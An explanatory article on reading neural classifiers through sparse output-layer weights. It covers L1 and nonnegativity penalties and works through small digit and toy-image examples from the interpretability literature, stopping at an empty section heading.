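# Reading which hidden units drive which classes from sparse output-layer weights

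## What does an output-layer weight say about a hidden unit and a class?

A neural classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a news story, to one of a fixed list of classes. Each layer computes a set of numbers from the numbers in the layer before it, and the last layer produces one score per class. A hidden unit is one quantity computed between the input and the scores, and its value for a given input is its activation. A single number, called the output weight, connects each hidden unit in the last layer before the output to each class.

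People who want to understand networks study output weights because they connect unnamed hidden units to named classes. If most of these weights are zero, a person can list the few hidden units that count for or against each class, and several research groups have offered such lists as a way to understand a classifier. How useful these lists are depends on what an output weight measures.

### From activations to probabilities

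The score of a class is its logit. For class $k$ the network computes

$$z_k = b_k + \sum_j w_{kj} h_j$$

where $h_j$ is the activation of hidden unit $j$, $w_{kj}$ is the output weight from that unit to the class, and $b_k$ is the bias, a constant that the class receives whatever the input. Each product $w_{kj} h_j$ is the unit's contribution to the logit. The weight is the same for every input, while the contribution rises and falls with the activation. An output weight is therefore a rate: if the activation of unit $j$ goes up by 0.1, the logit of class $k$ goes up by $0.1 \times w_{kj}$, on any input at all.

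The softmax function then turns the logits of all classes into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_l e^{z_l}}$$

Ayinde and Zurada (2018) treat these outputs as the probability of each class given the input in *Deep Learning of Nonnegativity-Constrained Autoencoders for Enhanced Understanding of Data*, where they build small classifiers for digits, toys and news stories. The formula itself guarantees only that the outputs are positive and sum to one. Only the differences between logits affect them, since the ratio of two outputs is $p_k / p_l = e^{z_k - z_l}$.

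For example, a classifier might have three hidden units, three classes and no biases, with activations of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.4 for some image. The output weights are (2, 0, 0) for "cat", (0, 3, 0) for "dog" and (0, 0, 1.5) for "bird". The logits are then 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 for cat, 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 for dog and 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 for bird, and softmax gives probabilities of about 0.66, 0.15 and 0.20. Dog has the largest weight but the lowest probability, because its unit is barely active on this image.

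The sign of a weight is easy to interpret when a unit's activation cannot be negative, because a positive weight can then only raise the class's logit and a negative weight can only lower it. Activations are never negative in two common kinds of unit, the sigmoid, whose values lie between 0 and 1, and the rectified linear unit, which replaces negative values with zero. Some methods first rescale each unit's activations to an average of zero, as Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) do in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* before fitting a sparse output layer. A unit with a positive weight then lowers the logit whenever its activation is below average.

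### Sparse rows and dense rows

The same activations can produce the same three logits from a matrix without a single zero in it:

| Class | Sparse weights | Contributions | Dense weights | Contributions | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2, 0, 0 | 1.8, 0, 0 | 1.2, −2.0, 2.3 | 1.08, −0.20, 0.92 | 1.8 |
| Dog | 0, 3, 0 | 0, 0.3, 0 | 1.1, −1.7, −1.3 | 0.99, −0.17, −0.52 | 0.3 |
| Bird | 0, 0, 1.5 | 0, 0, 0.6 | −0.8, 2.4, 2.7 | −0.72, 0.24, 1.08 | 0.6 |

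A reader can explain the sparse matrix in one sentence per class. The dense matrix is harder to explain this way, even with only three units. For dog, unit 1 adds 0.99 to the logit and the other two units subtract 0.69, so no single weight accounts for the result. For cat, unit 3 has the largest weight, but unit 1 contributes more to the logit. Although the two matrices agree on this image, they are different classifiers. On an image with activations 0.1, 0.9 and 0.4, the sparse matrix favours dog and the dense one favours bird.

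In a real layer, many small contributions can add up to a large effect. Suppose that each of 2,048 units contributes either +0.01 or −0.01 to a logit. Each contribution is easy to overlook, but if 1,100 are positive and 948 negative, the total is 1.52, enough to multiply the odds of that class against any other by about 4.6. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) describe the same difficulty in the inner layers of image networks. They usually look at the largest weights, which leaves a long tail of small ones, and they do not know how much that tail matters.

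Wong and colleagues tested a dense output layer that classified sentences as positive or negative with 91.51% accuracy. When the layer could use only the five hidden units with the largest weights, accuracy fell to 53.10%, close to chance. When it could use every unit except those five, accuracy was 91.28%. A reader would therefore learn almost nothing about how that layer reaches its answers by studying its five largest weights.

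The figure of 2,048 units comes from ResNet-50, a widely used image network whose last hidden layer has that many units. The standard version of the ImageNet collection of photographs has 1,000 classes, which makes 2,048,000 output weights. Wong and colleagues found that they could fit an accurate output layer with only about 20 units per class, or some 20,000 nonzero weights in all. That is still too many to read in one sitting, but a person interested in one class has only about 20 to look at. However, this is a new output layer fitted to the old hidden units, and its zeros come from a penalty on the weights during training. What a reader learns from it may not apply to the dense layer it replaced.

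### Weight diagrams

People have drawn weights as pictures for decades. Craven and Shavlik (1992) explained in *Visualizing Learning and Computation in Artificial Neural Networks* that networks are hard to understand because they encode what they have learned in a large number of real-valued parameters, and that pictures of those parameters can help.

The weights of an output layer are usually drawn as a grid with one row per class and one column per hidden unit. In the version that Ayinde and Zurada use, white means a positive weight, black a negative one and grey zero, and the area of each square is proportional to the size of the weight. This is called a Hinton diagram, and the documentation for the plotting library Matplotlib has a short recipe for drawing one (*Hinton diagrams*).

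Each row of such a diagram shows which units one class uses. Large white squares mark units that count for the class, and large black squares mark units that count against it. Each column shows which classes use one unit. In the sparse example above, the diagram has three white squares on its diagonal and grey everywhere else, so each class uses a single unit that no other class uses. The dense matrix has white or black squares in all nine cells. Its third column is white for cat, black for dog and white for bird, so a rise in unit 3 raises the scores for cat and bird and lowers the score for dog.

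Columns matter as much as rows because softmax compares classes with each other. If a unit had the same weight for every class, its column would show equal white squares. Changing the unit's activation would then move all the logits by the same amount and leave every probability unchanged, even though each row, read alone, would suggest that the unit matters to that class.

Diagrams of this kind suit small layers. One of Ayinde and Zurada's networks has ten units in its last hidden layer and three classes, so its diagram has 30 squares, which a reader can take in at a glance. The ImageNet layer would nearly fill a 1920 × 1080 screen at one pixel per weight.

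### Weight sparsity and activation sparsity

The word "sparse" has two meanings in this field. Weight sparsity means that most of the network's weights are zero or close to it, regardless of the input. Activation sparsity means that few hidden units are active for any one input, and which units are active can change with the input. Hoefler, Alistarh and colleagues (2021) distinguish the two by calling the per-input kind "ephemeral" in *Sparsity in Deep Learning*, a survey of more than 300 papers.

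The three-unit classifier can have sparse weights without sparse activations, or the reverse. With the sparse matrix and the activations 0.9, 0.1 and 0.4, most weights are zero but every unit is active. With the dense matrix and the activations 0.9, 0 and 0, every weight is nonzero but only one unit is active. A single decision is easy to explain in the second case, since each logit has just one nonzero term. Describing a class is still hard, because the next image may activate unit 2 or unit 3, whose weights are also nonzero for every class. A short list of the units that affect a class across all inputs requires weight sparsity.

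Much of the confusion comes from the name "sparse autoencoder", in which "sparse" describes the hidden units' activations, not the weights. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input from the activations of a hidden layer. Training a sparse autoencoder adds a penalty when a hidden unit's average activation over the training inputs strays from a small target. *Deep Learning of Part-based Representation of Data Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Hosseini-Asl, Zurada and Nasraoui, 2016) sets the target at 0.05. The conventional sparse autoencoder it uses for comparison also has a mild penalty on squared weights, which shrinks weights without making them exactly zero, so a sparse autoencoder can have no zero weights at all.

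Weight sparsity and activation sparsity often increase together. Hosseini-Asl and colleagues measured them separately and found that penalising negative weights made both the weights and the hidden activity sparser. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) constrained the two separately in one language model. In their sparsest models, about 1 in 1,000 weights is nonzero, compared with 1 in 4 activations. They also found that making the weights sparser made activations between the layers sparser than the activation constraint directly enforced. One kind of sparsity may therefore encourage the other, but showing that a model's activations are sparse does not show that its weights can be read.

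The evidence so far is mixed on whether weight sparsity makes a network readable. Hoefler and colleagues note that early research reported better interpretability after sparsification in networks with tens to hundreds of parameters, but they leave open whether this holds for models with millions or billions. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), roughly 15% and 10% of the nonzero weights in two sparse transformer language models had an interpretation that held up on fresh text, against about 1% in a comparable dense model. That is a large improvement, but most of the nonzero weights still had no interpretation that passed the test. An output layer has an advantage over a transformer's inner layers because each of its weights connects to a class whose meaning is known.

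### The two steps of a reading

An output-layer weight doesn't show what its hidden unit responds to. Suppose that "cat" has one nonzero weight, on unit 1. The row of weights would be the same whether unit 1 responds to whiskers, in which case the classifier works roughly as intended, or to sofas, in which case it relies on where people photograph their cats.

A full reading therefore has two steps. The first is to find which units a class uses, from the output weights. The second is to find what each of those units responds to, by looking at inputs or at earlier layers. Voss and colleagues compare the job to reverse-engineering a compiled program, where the weights are the instructions and make little sense until someone has worked out what the variables stand for. Their main tool is feature visualization, which produces an image that represents what a unit responds to and so serves as a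 kind of automatic variable name. Wong and colleagues also use it, along with LIME, a method that picks out the words or image regions that matter most to a unit in the examples that activate it most strongly. In very small networks, following the weights back to the pixels or words of the input is enough.

The second step can fail even when the first works perfectly. Some hidden units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, and *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* identifies them as one of the main obstacles to reading a network directly from its weights. A class may therefore have a short, exact list of units but no usable name for any of them.

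A person can read an output-layer weight without running the network, which is much of its appeal, but this leaves open how far the weight alone shows that a hidden unit drives a class. A class can use a unit without depending on it much. A unit drives a class if changing the unit's activation changes the probability of the class on real inputs. In the sparse example, setting unit 1 to zero lowers the probability of cat from 0.66 to 0.24. Setting unit 2 to zero lowers the probability of dog only from 0.15 to 0.11, although unit 2 has the larger weight. On the other image, where unit 2's activation is 0.9, setting it to zero lowers the probability of dog from 0.83 to 0.25. Whether unit 2 drives dog in practice therefore depends on how often real images activate it, which the weight matrix doesn't show.

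## How are output-layer weights made sparse?

Ordinary training rarely sets a weight to zero. It adjusts every weight to reduce classification error on the training inputs, and most hidden units correlate at least slightly with most classes, so a small nonzero weight usually fits the data a little better than zero. To make the output layer sparse, researchers add to the training loss a penalty that grows with the size of the weights. The penalty's shape near zero determines whether small weights become zero or only shrink.

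### Why an L1 penalty gives exact zeros

Take a single output weight $w$, and suppose that the training data alone favour the value $a$, so that the cost of moving away from it is $\frac{1}{2}(w-a)^2$. An L1 penalty of strength $\lambda$ adds $\lambda |w|$ to this cost, and a squared penalty adds $\frac{\lambda}{2} w^2$. The weights with the lowest total cost are

$$w_{\text{L1}} = \text{sign}(a)\,\max(|a| - \lambda,\ 0) \qquad\qquad w_{\text{squared}} = \frac{a}{1+\lambda}$$

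The L1 penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the size of the preferred weight, stopping at zero, while the squared penalty divides the preferred weight by a fixed number. With a strength of 0.3, L1 turns a preferred weight of 0.8 into 0.5 and a preferred weight of 0.2 into exactly 0. The squared penalty turns 0.8 into 0.615 and 0.2 into 0.154. Even at a strength of 30, it would only reduce 0.2 to about 0.006.

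The two penalties give different results because their slopes differ at zero. When the preferred weight is 0.2, moving $w$ from zero toward 0.2 initially lowers the loss on the data at a rate of 0.2. The L1 penalty rises at a rate of 0.3 however small the weight is, so the move would increase the total loss and the weight stays at zero. The squared penalty rises at a rate of $0.3w$, which is zero at $w = 0$, so a small enough move always lowers the total loss.

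L1 also shrinks the weights it doesn't set to zero. For example, weights that would be 0.8 and 0.4 without the penalty might become 0.5 and 0.1, changing their ratio from 2 to 5. A row of L1-penalised weights is therefore more reliable for identifying which units a class uses than for comparing how much it uses each one.

In a real layer, the preferred value of one weight depends on all the others. In *Regularization Paths for Generalized Linear Models via Coordinate Descent*, Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2010) update one weight at a time, holding the rest fixed, and cycle through the weights until they converge. At each update, the preferred value is the one that best fits the errors left by the other inputs. A zero can therefore mean that a hidden unit carries no information about the class or that other units already supply the same information. When several inputs are strongly correlated,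 L1 tends to give one a nonzero weight and set the others to zero.

Masumi Ishikawa used this kind of penalty in neural networks early on, in a method his 1996 paper calls *Structural Learning with Forgetting*. His earlier article, *モジュール構造ニューラルネットワークの学習* ("Learning of module-structured neural networks", 1992), explained that the network gradually forgets its connection weights, so that unnecessary connections fade out and a skeleton remains. In *A dynamical system perspective of structural learning with forgetting*, Miller and Zurada (1998) called the method an established way to produce skeletal networks by Laplace regularisation, another name for the L1 penalty.

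### Penalising only negative weights

Hosseini-Asl and colleagues chose a penalty that applies only to negative weights. They wanted a network that builds up its input by adding parts together, as one might build a face from eyes, a nose and a mouth. For each weight, their penalty function is

$$f(w) = \begin{cases} w^2 & w < 0 \\ 0 & w \ge 0 \end{cases}$$

They train the network in stages. Each hidden layer first learns as part of an autoencoder, with the penalty on both the weights that encode the input and the weights that reconstruct it. A softmax output layer then learns to classify from the activations of the last hidden layer, and its cost includes the same penalty:

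$$J = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p_{y_i}(x_i) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\sum_{k}\sum_{j} f(w_{kj})$$

Here $m$ is the number of training examples, $p_{y_i}(x_i)$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class of example $i$, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the penalty, which they set to 0.003 by trial and error. Finally, they fine-tune all the layers together for accuracy, penalising only the output layer. In one of their networks, this allowed 5.76% of the first-layer weights to turn negative.

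This penalty doesn't set any single weight to zero. The following table applies the one-weight calculation to four preferred weights, with a strength of 0.3 throughout:

| Preferred weight | L1 penalty | Squared penalty | Squared penalty on negative weights only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.615 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.154 | 0.2 |
| −0.2 | 0 | −0.154 | −0.154 |
| −0.8 | −0.5 | −0.615 | −0.615 |

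Positive weights keep their full size, and negative weights shrink without reaching zero. So any sparsity must come from how the weights combine once they can no longer cancel each other.

Hosseini-Asl and colleagues argue that if an autoencoder's weights can't be negative, only a fraction of each hidden unit's weights should stay away from zero. Suppose the autoencoder is reconstructing a 7, and one hidden unit adds a diagonal stroke with an unwanted loop at the end. An ordinary network can cancel the loop with negative weights from another unit. Without negative weights, no other unit can cancel it, so the image improves only if the first unit's weights to the loop's pixels fall towards zero. Each unit then keeps a few large weights, on pixels that belong together.

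Nonnegativity can make the output layer sparser in a similar way. If a unit is active on both 1s and 7s, a positive weight from that unit to the class "1" also raises the logit of "1" on every image of a 7, and no other unit can subtract the excess. Training can correct this by shrinking the weight, which makes the layer sparser, but it can also raise the logit of "7" even further, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. For the same reason, adding a large enough constant to all of each unit's output weights would make any dense output layer nonnegative without changing the probabilities. Nonnegativity therefore encourages a sparse output layer but doesn't guarantee one.

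Nonnegativity alone wasn't enough in hidden layers either. On photographs of faces, Hosseini-Asl and colleagues compared their penalty with two methods that impose nonnegativity as a hard constraint. Those methods mostly learned features that covered whole faces, whereas the softer penalty produced features with recognisable eyes, noses and mouths. They think this is because the hard constraint forces each unit to learn a more complex pattern. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.003 to 0.3 made the features sparser still and broke the faces into smaller parts. These findings come from visual inspection of first-layer weights, so they are only indirect evidence about output layers.

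### A smoothed L1 term

A squared penalty pushes hard on large negative weights and hardly at all on small ones. With $\alpha = 0.003$, the push towards zero is 0.0015 for a weight of −0.5 but only 0.00003 for a weight of −0.01. Ayinde and Zurada found that autoencoders trained this way still had many small negative weights, and they added an L1 term to remove them. For each weight, their penalty is

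$$f(w) = \begin{cases} \alpha_1\, \Gamma(w,\kappa) + \dfrac{\alpha_2}{2}\, w^2 & w < 0 \\ 0 & w \ge 0 \end{cases}$$

The function $\Gamma$ stands in for the absolute value. The true absolute value has a corner at zero, where it has no slope, and this can make training numerically unstable. Ayinde and Zurada therefore use a standard approximation that replaces the corner with a smooth curve:

$$\Gamma(w,\kappa) = \begin{cases} |w| & |w| > \kappa \\ \dfrac{w^2}{2\kappa} + \dfrac{\kappa}{2} & |w| \le \kappa \end{cases}$$

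They set $\alpha_1 = 0.0003$, $\alpha_2 = 0.003$ and $\kappa = 0.1$. They chose the first two values through a search on 9,000 held-out training images.

These settings have a consequence that Ayinde and Zurada don't discuss. For a negative weight within 0.1 of zero, the slope of the smoothed L1 term is

$$\frac{\alpha_1}{\kappa}\, w = \frac{0.0003}{0.1}\, w = 0.003w$$

The squared term has a slope of $\alpha_2 w$, which is also $0.003w$. Close to zero, the two terms are therefore the same penalty twice over, and together they act exactly like a squared penalty of strength 0.006. The constant push that allows L1 to produce exact zeros has gone:

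| Weight | Squared term alone | With a true L1 term | With the smoothed L1 term |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.0015 | 0.0018 | 0.0018 |
| −0.1 | 0.0003 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| −0.01 | 0.00003 | 0.00033 | 0.00006 |
| −0.001 | 0.000003 | 0.000303 | 0.000006 |

For a weight of −0.001, a true L1 term would make the push towards zero about 100 times stronger than it is with the squared term alone, but the smoothed term only doubles it. If the data loss did not depend on such a weight, plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 would remove 0.6% of it at each step, so the weight would keep shrinking but never reach zero.

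The added term still shifts the emphasis towards small negative weights, which is part of what Ayinde and Zurada wanted. It doubles the push on negative weights within 0.1 of zero but adds only 10% to the push on a weight of −1. Their histograms show fewer negative weights than the purely squared penalty gives. But a squared penalty of strength 0.006 would have had the same effect on every weight within 0.1 of zero, and they don't report a comparison with one.

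Neither term applies to positive weights, whatever their size, so a unit with a weight of 0.01 to every class would incur no penalty for those weights. Ayinde and Zurada write that large positive connections survive with smaller magnitudes, but under their formula, if positive weights shrink, they must do so indirectly, as the rest of the network changes.

It is also unclear whether Ayinde and Zurada penalise the output layer. The sum in their cost function covers only the encoding and decoding layers of an autoencoder, and unlike Hosseini-Asl and colleagues, they give no separate cost for the softmax layer. In their conclusion, they say they observed most of the softmax weights becoming nonnegative and sparse. If this description is complete, the sparse output weights in their digit and newswire classifiers are a by-product of penalties on earlier layers. But they may have kept the softmax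 penalty from the earlier work without mentioning it. This matters to anyone repeating the method, because sparsity that arises as a by-product may not appear in another network.

### Refitting the output layer

An alternative is to replace only the output layer of a trained network. Wong and colleagues do this by recording the last hidden layer's activations on the training inputs and fitting new weights to them. With the hidden units fixed, the objective is convex, so a solver can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally the best.

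Before the fit, each unit's activations are standardised to a mean of zero and a variance of one so that the L1 penalty doesn't depend on arbitrary differences in scale. Without this step, a unit whose activations are a tenth the size of another's would need a weight ten times larger to make the same contribution, and its L1 penalty would be ten times larger too. After standardising, a weight gives the change in the logit when the activation rises by one standard deviation. Dividing the weight by the unit's standard deviation converts it to the unit's original scale.

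The penalty is the elastic net, a mixture of L1 and squared penalties. For a classifier with several classes, Friedman and colleagues give an objective equivalent to

$$\min_{W,\,b}\; -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_{y_i}(\tilde h_i) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{k}\sum_{j}\left[\rho\,|w_{kj}| + \frac{1-\rho}{2}\, w_{kj}^2\right]$$

where $\tilde h_i$ holds the standardised activations for input $i$, $\lambda$ is the overall strength and $\rho$ is the share of L1 in the mixture. The biases carry no penalty. At $\rho = 1$ the penalty is pure L1, and at $\rho = 0$ it is purely squared. In the one-weight example, an even mixture with $\lambda = 0.3$ turns 0.8 into 0.565 and 0.2 into 0.043, so a weight of 0.2 survives that pure L1 would remove. Any preferred weight below 0.15 still becomes exactly zero. When Wong and colleagues timed their solver they used $\rho = 0.99$, which is almost pure L1.

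The small squared part of the penalty helps with correlated units. If several units are identical, a squared penalty gives them equal weights, while the L1 penalty is the same whichever of them carries the weight, so the selection can be erratic. Friedman and colleagues note that a mixture close to pure L1 behaves much like L1 but without this instability. This makes it less likely that a class's list includes one unit but omits its near-duplicate purely by accident.

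Exact zeros also depend on the solver. With an L1 penalty, ordinary gradient descent tends to step over zero. For example, if each step moves a weight by 0.001, a weight of 0.0004 goes to −0.0006 and then back. Wong and colleagues follow each gradient step with the thresholding rule, which sets any weight with magnitude below the threshold to exactly zero. Their solver fitted 100 penalty strengths on 50,000 small photographs in 33 minutes, whereas they put a standard gradient-based fit at about four hours for a single strength. On the full ImageNet collection, the 100 fits took about six hours.

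The right regularisation strength $\lambda$ isn't known in advance, so the solver fits the output layer at many strengths. It starts at the smallest $\lambda$ for which every weight is zero, leaving the classifier with only its biases. It then lowers $\lambda$ by about 7% at each step until it reaches a thousandth of the starting value. Each fit starts from the previous solution, which saves time because neighbouring solutions are similar. The resulting series of output layers is called the regularisation path, and it runs from a layer with no weights towards a dense one.

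A pure L1 path is easy to calculate for three uncorrelated units with preferred weights of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2:

| Strength $\lambda$ | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Units enter the model one after another as the penalty weakens. Wong and colleagues suggest that this order roughly ranks units by how useful they are for accuracy, and they think it may also be informative about the original dense layer. In the image networks they examined, units that entered earlier seemed more closely related in meaning to the class. The order is harder to interpret when units are correlated, since a unit may enter late only because a similar one is already in the model.

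To choose one layer from the path, Wong and colleagues measure every layer's accuracy on a held-out 10% of the training data, then take the sparsest layer whose accuracy is no more than 5% below the best. They describe this threshold as illustrative. An analyst with a different purpose could set another, so the length of a class's list of units partly depends on that choice. A stricter accuracy requirement gives longer lists, and a unit can be on a class's list at one threshold but not at another. Because the penalty applies to the whole matrix at once, one class may also have many more units than another.

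Pruning the original output layer, which means deleting its smallest weights, would take less computation. Wong and colleagues decided against this because statisticians have developed methods for fitting sparse linear models with guarantees of optimality. Refitting also lets the remaining weights adjust to the loss of the others, which pruning alone doesn't.

### What counts as a zero

A zero in a refitted layer is exact if the solver has run long enough. Wong and colleagues usually stop once the weights change by less than 0.0001 between steps. They find that the number of nonzero weights has settled by then. A unit whose weight for a class is exactly zero adds nothing to that class's logit on any input, so a reader can leave it out of the explanation without approximation.

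The nonnegativity penalties push weights close to zero, but not exactly to zero. This hardly matters in a small layer, but in a layer with thousands of units the small contributions can add up to a large effect. The method is therefore better suited to small networks, like those it was tested on, than to large ones.

A weight that looks like zero in a weight diagram may just be too small to see. Ayinde and Zurada scale the weights to lie between −1 and 1 and map them to shades of grey, with zero in the middle. On a screen with 256 shades, any weight smaller than about 1/250 of the largest looks the same as zero, and the eye can't tell neighbouring shades apart anyway. If the largest weight in the layer is 50, a weight of 0.2 looks like zero. When the area of a square shows the size of a weight, a weight one hundredth of the largest gets a square one tenth as wide, which is visible in a large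 diagram but easy to miss in a printed one. Before treating grey cells as absent connections, a reader can set those weights to exactly zero and check whether the classifier still gives the same answers.

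## What can be read from a digit classifier?

Jacek Zurada, who worked on both nonnegativity penalties, tested his nonnegative networks on handwritten digits from MNIST with several groups of colleagues. MNIST is a standard collection of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 28 by 28 pixels. Digits suit the purpose because a reader can name their parts. A 7 is a bar and a diagonal, and a 6 is a long curve and a loop. If a hidden unit responded only to the loop and its only large output weight was to "6", a reader could say in one sentence what the unit detects and which class it drives.

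### Digits built from strokes

Zurada (2014) says in a lecture abstract, *Towards Better Understanding of Data*, that networks are opaque partly because positive and negative terms cancel. He accepts a small loss of accuracy in exchange for features people can interpret.

Nonnegative weights prevent this cancellation. In *Learning Understandable Neural Networks With Nonnegative Weight Constraints*, Chorowski and Zurada (2015) imposed this constraint on networks for MNIST digits and news stories, and concluded that it made the networks easier to interpret. Hosseini-Asl and colleagues report that the digit network extracted characteristic parts of the digits but predicted slightly less accurately.

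A network without negative weights can classify digits, though it isn't obvious how. If every weight is nonnegative and each unit's activation rises with its input, adding ink to an image can't lower any logit. For example, drawing a bar across the top of a 1 turns it into a 7 but can't lower the logit of "1". The network can still change its answer to "7", because softmax depends only on the differences between logits and the logit of "7" can rise by more.

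In a strictly nonnegative network, evidence against "1" appears only as positive weights in the rows for other digits. A reader who wants to know why the network didn't classify an image as a 1 therefore has to look at those rows.

The biases also become more important. Ayinde and Zurada, citing Chorowski and Zurada, note that a multilayer network with nonnegative weights can divide a set of points into classes in any way if it has suitable negative biases. A negative bias works as a threshold. For example, a unit with a weight of 1 on each of two strokes and a bias of −1.5 receives a positive total only when both strokes are present.

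The part-based features are easiest to see in an autoencoder. Hosseini-Asl and colleagues trained one with 196 hidden units on MNIST, using their penalty on negative weights. Its units learned strokes and dots, and their weights covered smaller areas of the image than those of an ordinary sparse autoencoder. It also reconstructed the digits more accurately, with an error of 1.88 compared with 7.50 for the ordinary one.

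*Constrained Autoencoders for Data Representation and Dictionary Learning*, a 2017 magazine article by Ayinde and Zurada, shows how an autoencoder of this kind represents a single 6. Only 4 of its 196 units are active, with activations of 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.5. Adding the four corresponding strokes, weighted by these activations, approximately reproduces the 6, which a person can check by eye. But an autoencoder has no classes, so the example doesn't show which strokes count towards which digit.

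### Following a 2 through a small network

To connect parts to digits, Ayinde and Zurada built a classifier for just three of them: 1, 2 and 6. It has 784 inputs, one per pixel, followed by two hidden layers of ten units each and an output layer of three classes. It therefore has 7,970 weights, but only 30 of them are output weights. They then followed one test image of a 2 through the network:

| Layer | Most active units | Activations |
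|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 7, 4 | 0.13, 0.12 |
| Second hidden layer | 2, 6, 8, 10 | 0.0914, 0.0691, 0.0607, 0.0606 |

The network gives "2" a probability of 99.62%. Ayinde and Zurada explain this in three steps. Units 4 and 7 in the first layer each pick out a distinct part of the 2. Units 2, 6, 8 and 10 in the second layer are the most active because they have the strongest connections to those two. The class "2" gets the highest probability because it has the strongest connections to those four.

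The explanation is clear and uses the weights and activations together, as a reading should. However, the four second-layer units are less dominant than it suggests. The activations of the four units that Ayinde and Zurada name add up to 0.282, while those of the other six, which range from 0.0393 to 0.0528, add up to 0.265. If all ten units had the same weight to "2", the other six would contribute almost as much to its logit as the four. The explanation therefore depends on the row for "2" having much larger weights on the four units, and the paper shows those weights only as shades of grey.

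Another possible reason the four units are the most active is that their biases may be less negative than their neighbours', rather than their connections to units 4 and 7 being stronger. A sigmoid unit has an activation of 0.5 when its total input is zero, so an activation of 0.0914 requires a total input of about −2.3. If the unit's incoming weights are all nonnegative, only its bias can make the total negative, so the bias must be about −2.3 or lower.

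A single image also can't show that a unit is specific to one digit. The ten second-layer activations average 0.055, close to the training target of 0.05 for each unit's average. Unit 2 might be equally active on a typical 6. It would then add the same amount to each logit for a 2 and a 6, as a bias does, and wouldn't help distinguish them. Activations for images of a 1 and a 6 would have helped to test this, but Ayinde and Zurada report them only for the image of a 2.

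### Logits above 50

The Ayinde and Zurada magazine article prints the logits for the same image: 61.07 for "2", 55.39 for "6" and 53.16 for "1". The logit of "2" is ahead by 5.68 and 7.91, and these two gaps are enough to recover the probabilities:

$$p_{2} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-5.68} + e^{-7.91}} = \frac{1}{1 + 0.00341 + 0.00037} \approx 0.9962$$

The same calculation gives 0.0034 for "6" and 0.0004 for "1". Logits of 5.68, 0 and −2.23 would give the same probabilities, so we can't tell from the 99.62% why all three logits are above 50.

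The logits are surprisingly large given that the ten second-layer activations add up to only 0.547. If the output biases were zero, the activation-weighted average of the weights in the row for "2" would have to be about 112, compared with about 101 for "6" and 97 for "1". An image of a 2 would then contribute 87% as much to the logit of "1" as to the logit of "2", so the active units don't seem specific to "2".

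Alternatively, the biases might be large. If each were around 50, the weights would only need to supply the last few points of each logit, and the rows could be as sparse and distinct as the explanation implies. The weight diagram doesn't show which case is true, because its rescaled shades hide the size of the weights and it leaves out the biases.

In both cases, most of each logit is common to all three classes and has no effect on the answer. The gap of 5.68 between "2" and "6" is less than a tenth of the logit of "2", so a reader could account for nine tenths of that logit without explaining the decision. A penalty on negative weights doesn't discourage this shared part, because it doesn't apply to positive weights. The published logits are consistent with a large shared part in the weights but don't prove that there is one.

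Because the gap is 5.68, switching off unit 2 would make "6" win only if the unit contributed at least that much more to "2" than to "6". Its activation is 0.0914, so its weights to the two classes would have to differ by at least 62. For unit 10, the difference would have to be at least 94. These differences are plausible if the weights are in the hundreds but impossible if they lie between 0 and 10. Ayinde and Zurada don't report the weights or the effect of switching off a unit, so their example doesn't establish that any one of the four units drives "2".

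The network was also trained on only a tiny fraction of MNIST. The magazine article gives two incompatible counts, 150 training images in total and 30 of each digit, which would make 90. Ayinde and Zurada kept the network small on purpose. They say that classifying all ten digits would require a larger hidden layer, which might make the network harder to interpret.

That makes it difficult to know how much the penalty helped. A person might read 30 output weights easily even if none were zero. Ayinde and Zurada don't compare their network with an ordinary one of the same size trained on the same three digits. They write that the weights became sparse in every layer, but they don't count the zeros in the output layer. Ayinde's 2019 dissertation, *Receptive fields optimization in deep learning for enhanced interpretability*, presents the 1-2-6 network again, so the three publications provide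 one worked example between them.

### Toy animals, people and aeroplanes

Ayinde and Zurada tried a similar reading on NORB, a collection of photographs of 50 toys. They used three of its five categories: four-legged animals, human figures and aeroplanes. Their network took a 32 × 32 image and had ten units in its first hidden layer and five in its second. They looked at its responses to fifteen photographs, five from each class.

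The human figures gave the clearest result. Units 3, 6, 8 and 9 in the first layer and units 2 and 5 in the second responded mainly to them, and the network classified all five figures correctly. It got four of the five aeroplanes right. It mistook two of the animals for aeroplanes, with probabilities of 0.57 and 0.60.

The published figure for this network shows the weights into both hidden layers but not the output weights. Ayinde and Zurada linked the units to the classes by which photographs activated each unit. This shows what the units respond to, but not how the output layer weights them. A unit that responds to human figures could have a small weight to that class, or similar weights to all three classes.

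Their magazine article does have an output-weight diagram for NORB, from a simpler network with one hidden layer of ten units. They again say that the penalty made the output weights sparse.

Ayinde and Zurada say that the network misclassified the two animals partly because its hidden units hadn't captured significant features of those photographs. If a photograph leaves all five second-layer units almost inactive, each unit's contribution to the logits is likely to be small, leaving each logit close to its bias. The network would then give roughly the same answer for every such photograph. The two animals fit this pattern, since the network assigned both to the same wrong class with almost the same probability.

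If that is right, these two errors come from the biases rather than from any output weight, and a diagram of the output weights would mislead anyone looking for their cause. But Ayinde and Zurada offered the explanation after seeing the errors, and it rests on two photographs. They could have tested it by setting the five activations to zero and checking whether the network answered "aeroplane" with a probability near 0.6.

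### What nonnegative weights cost in accuracy

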